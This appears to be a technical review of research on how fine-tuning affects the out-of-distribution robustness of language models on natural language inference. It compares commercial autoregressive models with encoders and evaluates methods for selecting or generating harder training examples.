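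The three ANLI rounds account for about 70% of GPT-4o-mini's 11-point lead over DeBERTa-large on Challenge-OOD. ANLI is a questionable test for comparing these two models because crowdworkers wrote its items to fool BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa-large scores 29.4% on round 2 and 28.3% on round 3, below the 33% expected from guessing. DeBERTa is closely related to RoBERTa and probably makes some of the same mistakes.

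Without ANLI, GPT-4o-mini's lead on the challenge sets shrinks to 6.5 points. Most of the remaining lead comes from INLI-I, where a model can score higher by accepting weaker evidence for an entailment. On WANLI the two models are about equal. On COPA-NLI the encoders do no better than guessing, and Command R and GPT-4o-mini score only 5 points higher. Of the six models, only Gemini does well on it.

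### Are encoders still useful baselines?

Stacey and colleagues conclude that autoregressive models are substantially more robust than encoders and that researchers should stop using encoders as baselines for robustness. This advice is sound for many purposes, because a method that raises an encoder from 42% to 45% on Challenge-OOD is of little use to a developer who can get 60% from GPT-4o-mini for about $5.

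The commercial models are also newer and probably much larger, and they were pretrained on much more text, so generating text one token at a time may not be what makes them robust. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge the differences in size and pretraining, and add that current autoregressive models have had more research attention.

Older autoregressive models aren't especially robust. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT on 128 MNLI pairs, and it scored 59.3% on HANS. RoBERTa-large scored about 20 points higher with about one eighty-fifth as many parameters, but it had trained on all of MNLI, so the two models differ in more than type and size.

 

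The difference in the amount of training data is the easiest to remove. The encoders were trained on about 55 times as many SNLI pairs as the commercial models, and nobody knows whether that helped or hurt their accuracy on other data. Stacey and colleagues could train DeBERTa-large on the same 10,000 pairs very cheaply. Training GPT-4o-mini on all of SNLI would cost about $275 at the same price per pair.

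Even a fair comparison of this kind would show only which fine-tuned model is more accurate, not which one loses more accuracy through fine-tuning. Measuring that loss requires a score from before fine-tuning, which an encoder with a new classifier head doesn't have. The drop from SNLI to Challenge-OOD can't be used instead, because untuned GPT-4o-mini also scores 20 points lower on Challenge-OOD than on SNLI.

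Encoders also remain useful for research on methods that need access to the weights or the training loss, which commercial providers don't offer. But open autoregressive models allow the same access, so a researcher testing such a method could include one alongside an encoder.

### Test sets in the pretraining data

Commercial models may have seen some of the test sets during pretraining, a problem known as contamination. SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and WANLI had all been public for at least two years when OpenAI released this version of GPT-4o-mini in July 2024.

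If a model has memorised the labels for a share *m* of a test set and gets a share *a* of the other items right, its accuracy is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. Memorisation alone could raise accuracy on Challenge-OOD from DeBERTa-large's 48.4% to GPT-4o-mini's 59.6% only if *m* were 22%.

Memorisation on that scale seems unlikely. Untuned GPT-4o-mini scored only about 85% on SNLI and MNLI, which are older and more widely copied than the other datasets. INLI is a better check because Havaldar and colleagues published it in 2025, though they adapted it from older collections. GPT-4o-mini still beat DeBERTa-large by 15.6 points on INLI-I and 1.7 points on INLI-NLI.

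Contamination could also distort the comparison of scores before and after fine-tuning. Memorised labels would raise the untuned model's score, and fine-tuning might stop the model from using them, so accuracy would fall without any loss of ability. This can't explain all the losses, since GPT-4o-mini lost 7 points on INLI-NLI, which didn't exist when OpenAI trained the model.

Open models aren't necessarily easier to check for memorised test data. Boglioni and colleagues tried two detection methods on OPT and OLMo2. One checks whether the model assigns unexpectedly high probabilities to the least likely words in a text, and the other checks whether it can complete a test item from its opening words. The results were mostly inconclusive, though they suggest that the models hadn't memorised the test sets outright. OLMo2's training data is public, but searching it was harder than the researchers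 expected.

### Variation between training runs

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the classifier head and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS, accuracy varied more for some types of item than for others.

| HANS items | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, rule is right | 93 | 96 | 98 |
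| Subsequence, rule is right | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Constituent, rule is right | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Lexical overlap, rule is wrong | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Subsequence, rule is wrong | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Constituent, rule is wrong | 3 | 13 | 24 |

A model's overall HANS score hides much of this variation. Each row covers a sixth of the dataset, so a rise from 5% to 55% on the most variable row adds only 8 points to the overall score. Within that row, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76% on one kind of sentence, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which doesn't entail "The doctors saw the manager".

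The models also differed more on MNLI than one would expect from their scores. On average, two models gave different labels to 6.9% of the sentence pairs, or about 680 of 9,815. All 100 models were right on 6,526 pairs, and all were wrong on 526.

Stronger encoders seem to vary less between runs. With their own training program, Bhargava and colleagues found a standard deviation on HANS of 4 points for BERT-base, 2.4 for BERT-large, 1.7 for RoBERTa-base and 1 for RoBERTa-large. The figures for the two large models are rough because they come from only three runs each.

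This variation determines how small an improvement a study can detect. If scores have a standard deviation *σ* and a researcher runs each of two methods *n* times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). For BERT on the most variable HANS items, *σ* is 12 points, so with five runs of each method the standard error is 7.6 points. A difference of 15 points, about two standard errors, is therefore near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce.

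GPT-4o-mini's averages are steadier. Stacey and colleagues report standard deviations for each test set. If the variations on different test sets are independent, the model's Challenge-OOD average should vary by about 0.9 points between runs. With five runs per method, the standard error of a difference is about 0.55 points. Chance could therefore explain a one-point gain from a new choice of training data, but not the 11-point gap between GPT-4o-mini and DeBERTa-large. When Stacey and colleagues trained the baseline with 20 seeds, its Challenge-OOD average was 59.57%, compared with 59.62% from five seeds.

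### Does success on one test set predict success on another?

A developer can test a model on only a few OOD datasets and has to hope that the results hold on others. Boglioni and colleagues examined whether they do, using four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and measured its accuracy on seven OOD sets at many points during training. They left out neutral pairs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on every set.

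Two OOD scores may rise together simply because the model is getting better at NLI in general. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each OOD score from the in-distribution accuracy at the same checkpoint and kept the error of the prediction:

*e*<sub>t</sub><sup>d</sup> = *s*<sub>t</sub><sup>d</sup> − *f*<sup>d</sup>(*s*<sub>t</sub><sup>ID</sup>)

Here *s*<sub>t</sub><sup>d</sup> is the accuracy on test set *d* at checkpoint *t*, *s*<sub>t</sub><sup>ID</sup> is the in-distribution accuracy at that checkpoint, and *f*<sup>d</sup> is a curve that predicts one from the other. The partial correlation between two test sets is the ordinary correlation between their errors:

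*ρ* = corr(*e*<sup>d1</sup>, *e*<sup>d2</sup>)

It is positive if checkpoints that do better than expected on one set also tend to do so on the other. The invented numbers below show how much the adjustment can matter.

| ID accuracy | HANS | Expected | Error | RTE | Expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 51 | 52 | −1 |
| 70 | 52 | 54 | −2 | 57 | 56 | +1 |
| 80 | 56 | 58 | −2 | 61 | 60 | +1 |
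| 90 | 64 | 62 | +2 | 63 | 64 | −1 |

The HANS and RTE scores correlate at 0.80 because both rise during training. But their partial correlation is −1, because every checkpoint that scores higher than expected on HANS scores lower than expected on RTE.

In the real data, Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the partial correlations between test sets. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were no stronger in larger models, and they were similar overall for SNLI and MNLI training.

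Some of this inconsistency may be noise. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so a training run provides fewer independent observations than it has checkpoints, and strong correlations can arise by chance. The method also compares checkpoints of a single model, while developers usually want to choose between different models.

The final scores are more useful for that choice. They are averages over three runs for the largest models in each family after training on SNLI.

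| Test set | OPT, 30 billion | OLMo2, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT scores higher on MNLI and SciTail, but OLMo2 scores much higher on the harder ANLI and PAWS, so a developer's choice between them would depend on the test sets used. Both models are autoregressive and about the same size, so OLMo2's advantage on the harder sets probably comes from its newer and more extensive pretraining.

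The commercial models and encoders trained on SNLI show similar reversals. Gemini has the best Challenge-OOD average of the six models but scores 73.4% on SciTail, below both DeBERTa models and 12 points below Command R.

Larger models don't always do better on OOD sets either. After training on SNLI, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one on all seven OOD sets. It also scored 10 points lower on SNLI, so it may have learned less from the 128 examples.

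### Which test sets are still difficult?

Some popular test sets no longer reveal much about robustness. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) describes a study in which Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues collected 101 pairings of training and test data from papers published between 2020 and 2022. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, including RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2, OPT and T5. For 14 pairings across several language tasks, at least one model scored over 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points out-of-distribution, so they consider these pairings poor tests of robustness.

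They also looked at challenge sets, which researchers design to expose particular weaknesses. The table gives the best score by any model with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy, and how far it falls below that model's in-distribution accuracy.

| Challenge set | Best accuracy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| ANLI round 2 | 53.5 | 38.6 |
| ANLI round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
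| HANS, subsequence items | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| HANS, constituent items | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| SNLI pairs that people edited to change the label | 82.9 | 9.2 |
| Hard part of SNLI | 85.5 | 6.6 |
| Hard part of MNLI, matched | 88.4 | 3.0 |

The best pre-BERT network that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 72.7% on the hard part of SNLI, which consists of examples that a hypothesis-only classifier mislabels. Stronger models therefore seem to depend much less on clues in the hypothesis. ANLI remains difficult, and fine-tuned commercial models have their largest lead over SNLI-trained encoders on it.

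That lead is much smaller against the best models in this study. GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 MNLI pairs scores 68.7%, 56.6% and 52.6% on the three ANLI rounds, about 3 points higher than those models on each. The comparison somewhat favors the older models because it uses the best result from many, but it suggests that good open models could nearly match a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini even before OpenAI released it.

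Mistral-7B, a small open model, did poorly when Gupta and colleagues gave it solved examples but did not fine-tune it, scoring below 70% even on the standard NLI test sets. A developer using such a model has much more to gain from fine-tuning and less to lose than one using GPT-4o-mini.

Gupta and colleagues also trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI and found smaller shortfalls on several challenge sets, including all parts of HANS. They take this as a sign that better training data improves robustness. But the model scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test set, which leaves less room for a shortfall. For example, a model that scores 78% on every test set has no shortfall, but it is less accurate on a challenge set than a model that falls from 92% to 82%.

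## Choosing harder training examples

Customers who fine-tune a model through an API can't change how it trains, but they can choose its training examples. Stacey and colleagues tested whether a better choice of SNLI pairs would preserve more of GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on other data. They kept the training set at 10,000 pairs, because providers charge for each one, and filled part of it with harder pairs. Most SNLI pairs are easy, and a model can get many of them right from clues that fail on other data. Harder pairs should make those clues less useful.

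The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on 10,000 random SNLI pairs. This is the baseline.
2. Take another 10,000 SNLI pairs as candidates and score their difficulty.
3. Add the 500 hardest candidates for each label, or 1,500 in total.
4. Remove 500 of the original pairs for each label at random.
5. Fine-tune the model again, from its untuned state, on the new set of 10,000.

Because the label counts stay the same, the model can't improve merely by seeing one label more often.

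### Four ways to pick the examples

Uncertainty sampling picks the pairs on which the baseline model is least sure of its answer. It measures this by the entropy of the prediction:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>y</sub> ln *p*<sub>y</sub>

Here *p*<sub>y</sub> is the probability that the model gives to label *y*, and the sum covers all three labels. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.367 + 0.367 + 0.347, or about 1.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum for three labels is ln 3, or 1.10. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.15, so the rule would not select that pair.

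Entropy doesn't depend on the official label. If the model assigns 97% probability to "contradiction" and the dataset's label is "entailment", the entropy is still 0.15. This is useful because when a model confidently predicts a different label, the official one is often wrong. But the rule needs answer probabilities, so Stacey and colleagues could use it only with GPT-4o-mini.

Difficulty score sampling, which needs no probabilities, uses the untuned GPT-4o-mini to rate the difficulty of each labeled candidate pair from 1 to 10. The highest-rated pairs go into the training set.

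Misclassified sampling takes candidates that the baseline model gets wrong. If the model is as accurate on the candidates as on the SNLI test set, it gets about 750 of the 10,000 candidates wrong, so this rule probably replaced only about half as many pairs as the other rules.

Concatenative hypothesis sampling makes new examples by joining three hypotheses that share a premise. The joined hypothesis is a contradiction if any part is one. Otherwise it is neutral if any part is neutral, and an entailment only if all three parts are. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the three hypotheses might be "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The joined hypothesis is a contradiction because the third part contradicts the premise. If the third part were "Dogs are moving" instead, the joined hypothesis would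 be neutral, because the premise doesn't say whether the dogs are chasing a stick.

The labelling rule occasionally fails. "He is on his way to work" and "He has never had a job" are each neutral given a premise about a man at a bus stop, but they can't both be true. Joining hypotheses also weakens the link between long hypotheses and the neutral label, because the joined ones have about 24 tokens whatever their label.

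### Results

One of the researchers also read 50 examples from most of the sets and judged whether the labels were right. The table gives accuracy for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over five training runs except for the untuned model.

| Training set | SNLI (ID) | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD | Wrong labels among the added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 85.02 | 64.75 | 83.03 | |
| Baseline | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 | 4% (ordinary SNLI pairs) |
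| Random replacement | 92.55 | 59.51 | 79.16 | |
| Misclassified | 92.32 | 59.39 | 78.62 | 54% |
| Joined hypotheses | 92.56 | 60.77 | 78.93 | Not reported |
| Difficulty score | 92.66 | 60.46 | 79.92 | 16% |
| Uncertainty | 92.80 | 61.07 | 80.28 | 24% |

Uncertainty sampling did best on all three measures, though none of the gains on Challenge-OOD is statistically significant with five runs. The Standard-OOD changes are hard to interpret because random replacement alone changed that average by half a point.

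Stacey and colleagues attribute the failure of misclassified sampling to label errors. If the model gets 7.5% of the candidates wrong and 54% of those have wrong labels, then about 4% of all candidates are both misclassified and mislabelled, which matches the error rate in SNLI. Misclassified sampling therefore seems to select nearly every mislabelled example in the pool.

Uncertainty sampling probably added almost as many mislabelled pairs as misclassified sampling did, about 360 (24% of 1,500) compared with about 405. But it also added many more correctly labelled hard pairs, about 1,140 compared with about 345, which may explain its advantage. These figures are rough, because each error rate comes from one person's judgement of 50 examples.

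Uncertainty sampling needs two fine-tuning runs, which cost about $10 in total. Spending the same amount on a single run with 20,000 random pairs doesn't improve Challenge-OOD, so the money is better spent on selection. Joined hypotheses and difficulty scores don't need the baseline model, so they take only one run.

### Most of the gain comes from one test set

Stacey and colleagues compared uncertainty sampling with the baseline again, using 20 runs of each. The gain on Challenge-OOD shrank from 1.45 points to 0.94 but became statistically significant. If the test sets vary independently, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points with five runs and 0.3 with 20. Both results are therefore about what one would expect if the real gain were roughly one point.

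But that gain is very uneven. The table separates COPA-NLI, the test of causes and effects, from the other five Challenge-OOD sets. Each row compares a selection rule with the baseline trained on the same dataset.

| Selection rule | Change on COPA-NLI | Average change on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | +0.28 | −0.18 |
| Misclassified | +6.74 | −1.62 |
| Joined hypotheses | +6.64 | +0.06 |
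| Difficulty score | +2.64 | +0.49 |
| Uncertainty, 5 runs | +7.48 | +0.25 |
| Uncertainty, 20 runs | +4.44 | +0.23 |
| Uncertainty, training on MNLI | −0.06 | +1.71 |

After SNLI training, COPA-NLI accounts for 86% of the gain from uncertainty sampling with five runs and 79% with twenty, and for nearly all of the gain from joined hypotheses. Difficulty scores did better on the other test sets, raising accuracy by at least one percentage point on all three ANLI rounds, but Stacey and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment with more runs.

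It isn't clear why COPA-NLI benefits so much. Its hypotheses are long because each compares two possible causes or effects, and a model that has learned from SNLI to associate long hypotheses with "neutral" would answer "entailment" too rarely. Joined hypotheses should weaken that association, and uncertain pairs may too. Counting how often each model answers "entailment" on COPA-NLI would test this explanation.

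In the five-run comparison, uncertainty sampling recovers 1.45 of the 5.13 points that GPT-4o-mini lost on Challenge-OOD after SNLI training, or 28%. In the larger comparison, it recovers about 18%. Without COPA-NLI, the loss averages 4.7 points and the method recovers only about a quarter of a point, so a developer who doesn't need a model to compare causes would hardly notice the difference. The method also doesn't reduce the large loss on SciTail, where, over 20 runs, the model trained on uncertain pairs scores a point below the baseline.

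The MNLI experiment is better evidence of a general improvement than the SNLI one. Choosing MNLI pairs by uncertainty sampling raised accuracy from 56.76% to 58.18% on Challenge-OOD, by about 2 points on each ANLI round and on INLI-I, and from 90.73% to 91.09% on MNLI itself. Standard-OOD accuracy didn't change. However, the result comes from fewer runs than the SNLI result, and MNLI training had lost 8 points to begin with. Repeating the MNLI experiment with 20 runs would be more informative than another test on SNLI.

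### Variations on uncertainty sampling

Stacey and colleagues also changed how many SNLI pairs they replaced and which ones.

| Version | SNLI | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 replaced, 5 runs | 92.80 | 61.07 | 80.28 |
| 1,500 replaced, 20 runs | 92.60 | 60.51 | 79.91 |
| 3,000 replaced | 92.73 | 59.41 | 81.11 |
| 4,500 replaced | 92.61 | 60.21 | 81.31 |
| 1,500 replaced, adding only pairs the baseline gets right | 92.68 | 59.51 | 80.90 |
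| 1,500 replaced, removing the pairs the baseline is surest of | 92.83 | 60.68 | 80.35 |

They conclude that replacing too many pairs hurts accuracy on hard data, perhaps because hard pairs become over-represented. The evidence is weak, because the 20-run result for replacing 1,500 pairs is only 0.3 points higher on Challenge-OOD than the result for replacing 4,500, while replacing 4,500 is 1.4 points better on Standard-OOD. A developer with varied data might well prefer to replace 4,500.

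However, part of that improvement may come from a change in how the model assigns labels. Compared with the baseline, the model trained on 4,500 uncertain pairs gained 2.8 points on SciTail and 2.3 on WANLI but lost 3.8 on INLI-I. The MNLI-trained model, which seemed to apply the entailment label more strictly, showed the same pattern.

Keeping only pairs that the baseline gets right should reduce label errors, but it eliminated the gain on Challenge-OOD. The useful examples therefore seem to include many that the baseline gets wrong, and a developer can't easily keep these while discarding the mislabelled ones. Having GPT-4o-mini rate the correctness of each label and adding that rating to the difficulty score lowered accuracy on Challenge-OOD from 60.46% to 59.82%.

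Choosing which pairs to remove made little difference. SNLI has so many easy pairs that the model probably learns much the same from those that remain.

Harder training pairs helped on easy test pairs as well as hard ones. On parts of MNLI that other researchers had sorted by difficulty, uncertainty sampling gained 1.7 points on the hard part, 1.4 on the ambiguous part and 1.1 on the easy part. In the maths experiment, replacing 15% of the training problems with uncertain ones raised average accuracy on other datasets by 0.15 points, and replacing half raised it by 0.75.

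### Finding hard examples during training

Developers with full access to a model can watch how its predictions change as it trains. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used these changes to sort training examples. They recorded the probability *p*<sub>e</sub> that RoBERTa-large gave to an example's official label after each pass *e* through the data. Over *E* passes, the example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities and its variability is their standard deviation:

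- *μ* = (1/*E*) Σ *p*<sub>e</sub>
- *σ* = √((1/*E*) Σ (*p*<sub>e</sub> − *μ*)²)

Suppose a model assigns an example's label probabilities of 0.3, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6 over five training passes. The confidence is their mean, 0.60, and the variability is their standard deviation, 0.23. That variability is high, so Swayamdipta and colleagues would call the example ambiguous. An easy example has high confidence and low variability. An example whose probability stays near 0.05 is hard to learn and often has the wrong label.

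They then trained new models on only the most ambiguous third of a dataset. They tested these models out of distribution on NLI Diagnostics, which groups sentence pairs by the kind of linguistic knowledge needed to label them.

| Training data | SNLI test | Diagnostics after SNLI | MNLI matched | Diagnostics after MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 65.0 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 64.6 |
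| Hardest third to learn | 91.8 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 65.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 66.9 |

Training on the ambiguous third of the examples gave almost 2 points more on the diagnostic pairs than training on the full dataset, with no real loss on the training distribution. The gain is similar in size to Stacey's. But these scores are the best of three runs, not averages, and taking the best run tends to favour the method whose results vary most.

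Training only on ambiguous examples doesn't always work. On WinoGrande, a dataset about what a missing word refers to, RoBERTa did no better than guessing after training on the most ambiguous 17% of examples. Replacing a tenth of these with easy examples fixed the problem. A model that can already do the task, like GPT-4o-mini, may need them less, and Stacey's training sets already contained plenty of easy examples.

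A developer who has only the finished model can use entropy in place of variability. High entropy can mean that the model hasn't learned something or that people disagree about the answer, and a developer with only one prediction per pair can't tell which. Variability partly shares this drawback. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that low confidence often went with disagreement among SNLI's labellers, and that variability added little information about disagreement once confidence was known.

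### Removing predictable examples

A developer can also delete predictable examples instead of looking for ambiguous ones. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) with an algorithm called AFLite. They trained RoBERTa-large on a tenth of SNLI and used it to turn each remaining pair into a vector. Then they repeatedly split the pairs at random, trained a linear classifier on one part and had it label the rest. If the classifiers label a pair correctly 19 of the 20 times it is held out, its predictability score is 0.95. AFLite deletes the pairs with the highest scores and repeats the splitting and scoring on the rest until few predictable pairs are left.

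This reduced SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-large on the HANS pairs that break each overlap rule.

| Rule that fails | Trained on all pairs | Filtered pairs | Random pairs, same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 88.4 | 94.1 | 56.6 |
| Subsequence | 28.2 | 46.3 | 19.6 |
| Constituent | 21.7 | 38.5 | 13.8 |

These improvements are large, but the right answer to every one of these pairs is "non-entailment", so a model that answered "entailment" less often would improve too. Ruling this out requires testing on the HANS pairs that fit the rules. Results on broader tests were mixed. Filtering raised accuracy on diagnostic pairs that need world knowledge from 51.8% to 53.9%, but training on a random sample gave 56.4%. Filtering also lowered accuracy on pairs about who did what to whom from 72.6% to 69.9%.

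Filtering also seems to concentrate doubtful labels. After a stricter filter left 92,000 training pairs, RoBERTa trained and tested on filtered data scored 62.6%, down from 92.6% on ordinary SNLI. Le Bras and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary scores overstate what models can do. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so people must disagree on some of the remaining pairs.

### Examples that a model forgets

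Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, kept the whole dataset but trained longer on its hard examples. They call an example forgettable if the model gets it right at one point in training and wrong later, or never gets it right. They looked for these examples with a very simple network that averages the word vectors in each sentence, and found 63,390 among MNLI's 392,703 training pairs.

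Many forgettable pairs are minority examples, whose labels differ from what a common shortcut would predict. In MNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions contain a word such as "not" or "never" in the hypothesis, compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable pairs, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%, so negation does not predict contradiction. Word overlap also fails as a shortcut, since entailed hypotheses normally share more words with their premises than other hypotheses do, but those in forgettable pairs share fewer.

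Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI for three passes, then on the forgettable pairs for three more at a lower learning rate. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. Extra training on the same number of random pairs gave only 63.6% on HANS. The HANS score includes pairs for which the overlap rules give the right answer, so a general reluctance to answer "entailment" can't easily explain the gain. Training on forgettable pairs alone worked badly. Just Train Twice, a later method, uses a similar idea and gives extra weight to examples the model got wrong.

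The forgettable pairs from the simple network worked slightly better than those from BERT, which gave 68.9%. This suggests that one model can pick the examples for another to train on, which matters for customers of commercial models. Stacey and colleagues scored only 10,000 candidates to save money. A developer could instead train a small open model on all 550,000 SNLI pairs, calculate variability or forgetting for each, and upload the best 1,500 along with ordinary pairs. That would avoid the small pool and the need for answer probabilities, but it is not known whether the chosen pairs would suit a model as capable as GPT-4o-mini.

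### Difficulty and coverage

Recent results for other tasks give some reason to doubt that selecting training examples by difficulty helps. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They used one of five difficulty scores, including confidence and variability, to select from 1% to 75% of the training data. Random selection did as well or better in many cases.

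They attribute this to coverage, since hard examples may all come from a few parts of a dataset and leave the model with too little training on the rest. They grouped similar examples into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the selected data with its share of the full data. Subsets that differed more from the full data gave lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Subset size may explain some of this correlation, because small subsets tend to represent the full data poorly and also give the model less to learn from.

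Stacey's method largely avoids the problem, because 85% of its training set is still a random sample of SNLI. Pandia and colleagues also tested their models on questions from the same datasets, where matching the full data is an advantage. Choosing one example from each cluster to maximise coverage worked about as well as random selection or slightly better. Better coverage of SNLI would probably help little for a model that must work outside it, since even a perfectly representative sample contains only photo captions and the hypotheses crowdworkers wrote for them.

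## Adding generated or edited examples

A language model can cheaply write pairs about subjects that SNLI's photo captions don't cover. Stacey and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new NLI pairs before any fine-tuning. They replaced SNLI pairs in the training set with up to 500 of the new pairs per label, then fine-tuned the same model on the resulting 10,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini therefore learned partly from its own output, without help from a stronger model.

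### What the prompts ask for

For the short and simple data, the model writes a premise and a hypothesis of one sentence each. The prompts cover 51 subjects and kinds of text, such as a book review, a medical procedure, a poem and orders on a submarine. The long and simple data has four-sentence premises, but the hypothesis may still depend on only one of those sentences.

For the long and complex data, most prompts tell the model to pick two sentences from the premise and write a hypothesis that involves both. Each label has two prompts.

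| Label | One prompt | The other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Write a sentence that the two chosen sentences imply | Write a very short fact that a specific part of the premise implies, but not an obvious one |
| Neutral | Write a sentence that relates to both but doesn't follow from them | Write two sentences, one that follows and one that doesn't |
| Contradiction | Contradict one chosen sentence and mention something related to the other | Write two sentences, one that follows and one that contradicts a chosen sentence |

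Suppose the premise includes "Maria opened the bakery at five" and "The first loaves went into the oven at six". An entailed hypothesis could be "The oven was in use an hour after Maria opened the bakery". A model has to combine the two sentences to infer this.

These prompts may also create a new shortcut. None of them specifies a two-sentence entailment, and one specifies very short entailments, so a model could learn that a long hypothesis is never entailed. SNLI already contains a similar clue.

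The last kind of data imitates the five genres in MNLI's training set. Stacey and Rei (2024) used an older GPT-3 model to generate these pairs without labels in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, and GPT-4o-mini later labelled them.

### Results for three models

| Model and training data | SNLI | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
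| **GPT-4o-mini**, untuned | 85.02 | 64.75 | 83.03 |
| SNLI only | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| With MNLI genres | 92.59 | 58.90 | 83.20 |
| With short and simple | 92.47 | 58.81 | 83.29 |
| With long and simple | 92.53 | 58.43 | 82.46 |
| With long and complex | 92.26 | 60.87 | 82.24 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash**, untuned | 82.39 | 76.85 | 79.15 |
| SNLI only | 92.61 | 65.90 | 81.38 |
| With short and simple | 92.54 | 64.40 | 83.63 |
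| With long and complex | 92.59 | 68.72 | 83.53 |
| **Command R**, SNLI only | 91.14 | 59.48 | 82.51 |
| With short and simple | 91.04 | 56.45 | 83.64 |
| With long and complex | 91.22 | 58.24 | 83.78 |

With short and simple data, GPT-4o-mini regained all the accuracy on Standard-OOD that it had lost to SNLI training, without losing accuracy on SNLI. The recovery was uneven across datasets, with scores more than 3 points above the untuned model's on both halves of MNLI but about 3 points below on both SciTail and INLI-NLI.

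Long and complex data worked best on the hard test sets, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini had lost on Challenge-OOD. For GPT-4o-mini, the whole gain comes from ANLI, where accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points across the three rounds. ANLI's premises are whole passages, so the gain may come from training on longer premises. Long and simple data raised accuracy just as much on the first two rounds, but lowered it by 2.8 points on the third, where long and complex data raised it by 2.0.

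Command R lost 1.24 points on Challenge-OOD when trained on the complex data, nearly all of it on COPA-NLI and INLI-I. Because Command R generates text slowly, Stacey and colleagues trained it on pairs generated by GPT-4o-mini. Generated data may work best for the model that generated it. Training Gemini on GPT-4o-mini's pairs would test this.

Stacey and colleagues attribute the simple data's poor Challenge-OOD results to its low difficulty. One of them rated the difficulty of 50 examples of each kind from 1 to 10. The short and simple pairs averaged 3.40, ordinary SNLI pairs 3.84, and the long and complex pairs 4.52. The long and complex pairs also had more wrong labels, 12% compared with 4% for the other two kinds.

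The results for Gemini and Command R support this explanation, since short and simple data lowered their scores on most Challenge sets. The evidence from GPT-4o-mini is weaker, because its accuracy fell by 9.4 points on INLI-I but rose by an average of 0.9 points across the other five Challenge sets.

### A stricter standard for entailment

GPT-4o-mini's drop on INLI-I resembles the effect of training on MNLI, which seems to make the model require more explicit support for an entailment. The table compares the two on the test sets where results differed most between SNLI and MNLI training, excluding COPA-NLI.

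| Test set | SNLI only | SNLI with short and simple data | MNLI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | 72.55 | 81.67 | 85.58 |
| INLI-NLI | 80.21 | 84.76 | 86.05 |
| WANLI | 60.62 | 64.11 | 65.54 |
| INLI-I | 61.42 | 52.02 | 47.10 |

On each of these sets, the generated pairs closed between 66% and 78% of the gap between the SNLI-trained model and the MNLI-trained one. Much of their benefit may therefore come from correcting SNLI's labelling habits rather than from new subject matter. COPA-NLI doesn't fit this pattern, because MNLI training lowered accuracy by 6 points and the generated pairs left it unchanged. Gemini doesn't fit either. Its SciTail score rose by 11 points with the short and simple data, which accounts for nearly all of its Standard-OOD gain, but its INLI-I score barely changed.

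When Stacey and colleagues added the same kind of data to MNLI instead of SNLI, the Standard-OOD gain disappeared. Accuracy was 85.60% without generated data, 85.55% with short and simple data and 85.86% with long and complex data. They suggest that MNLI's five genres already provide enough variety. Alternatively, the generated pairs may mainly make an SNLI-trained model stricter, which would add little to a model that MNLI had already made strict. A developer could test these explanations by generating 1,500 pairs about photographs with the same prompts. If the Standard-OOD gain remained, it wouldn't require new subjects.

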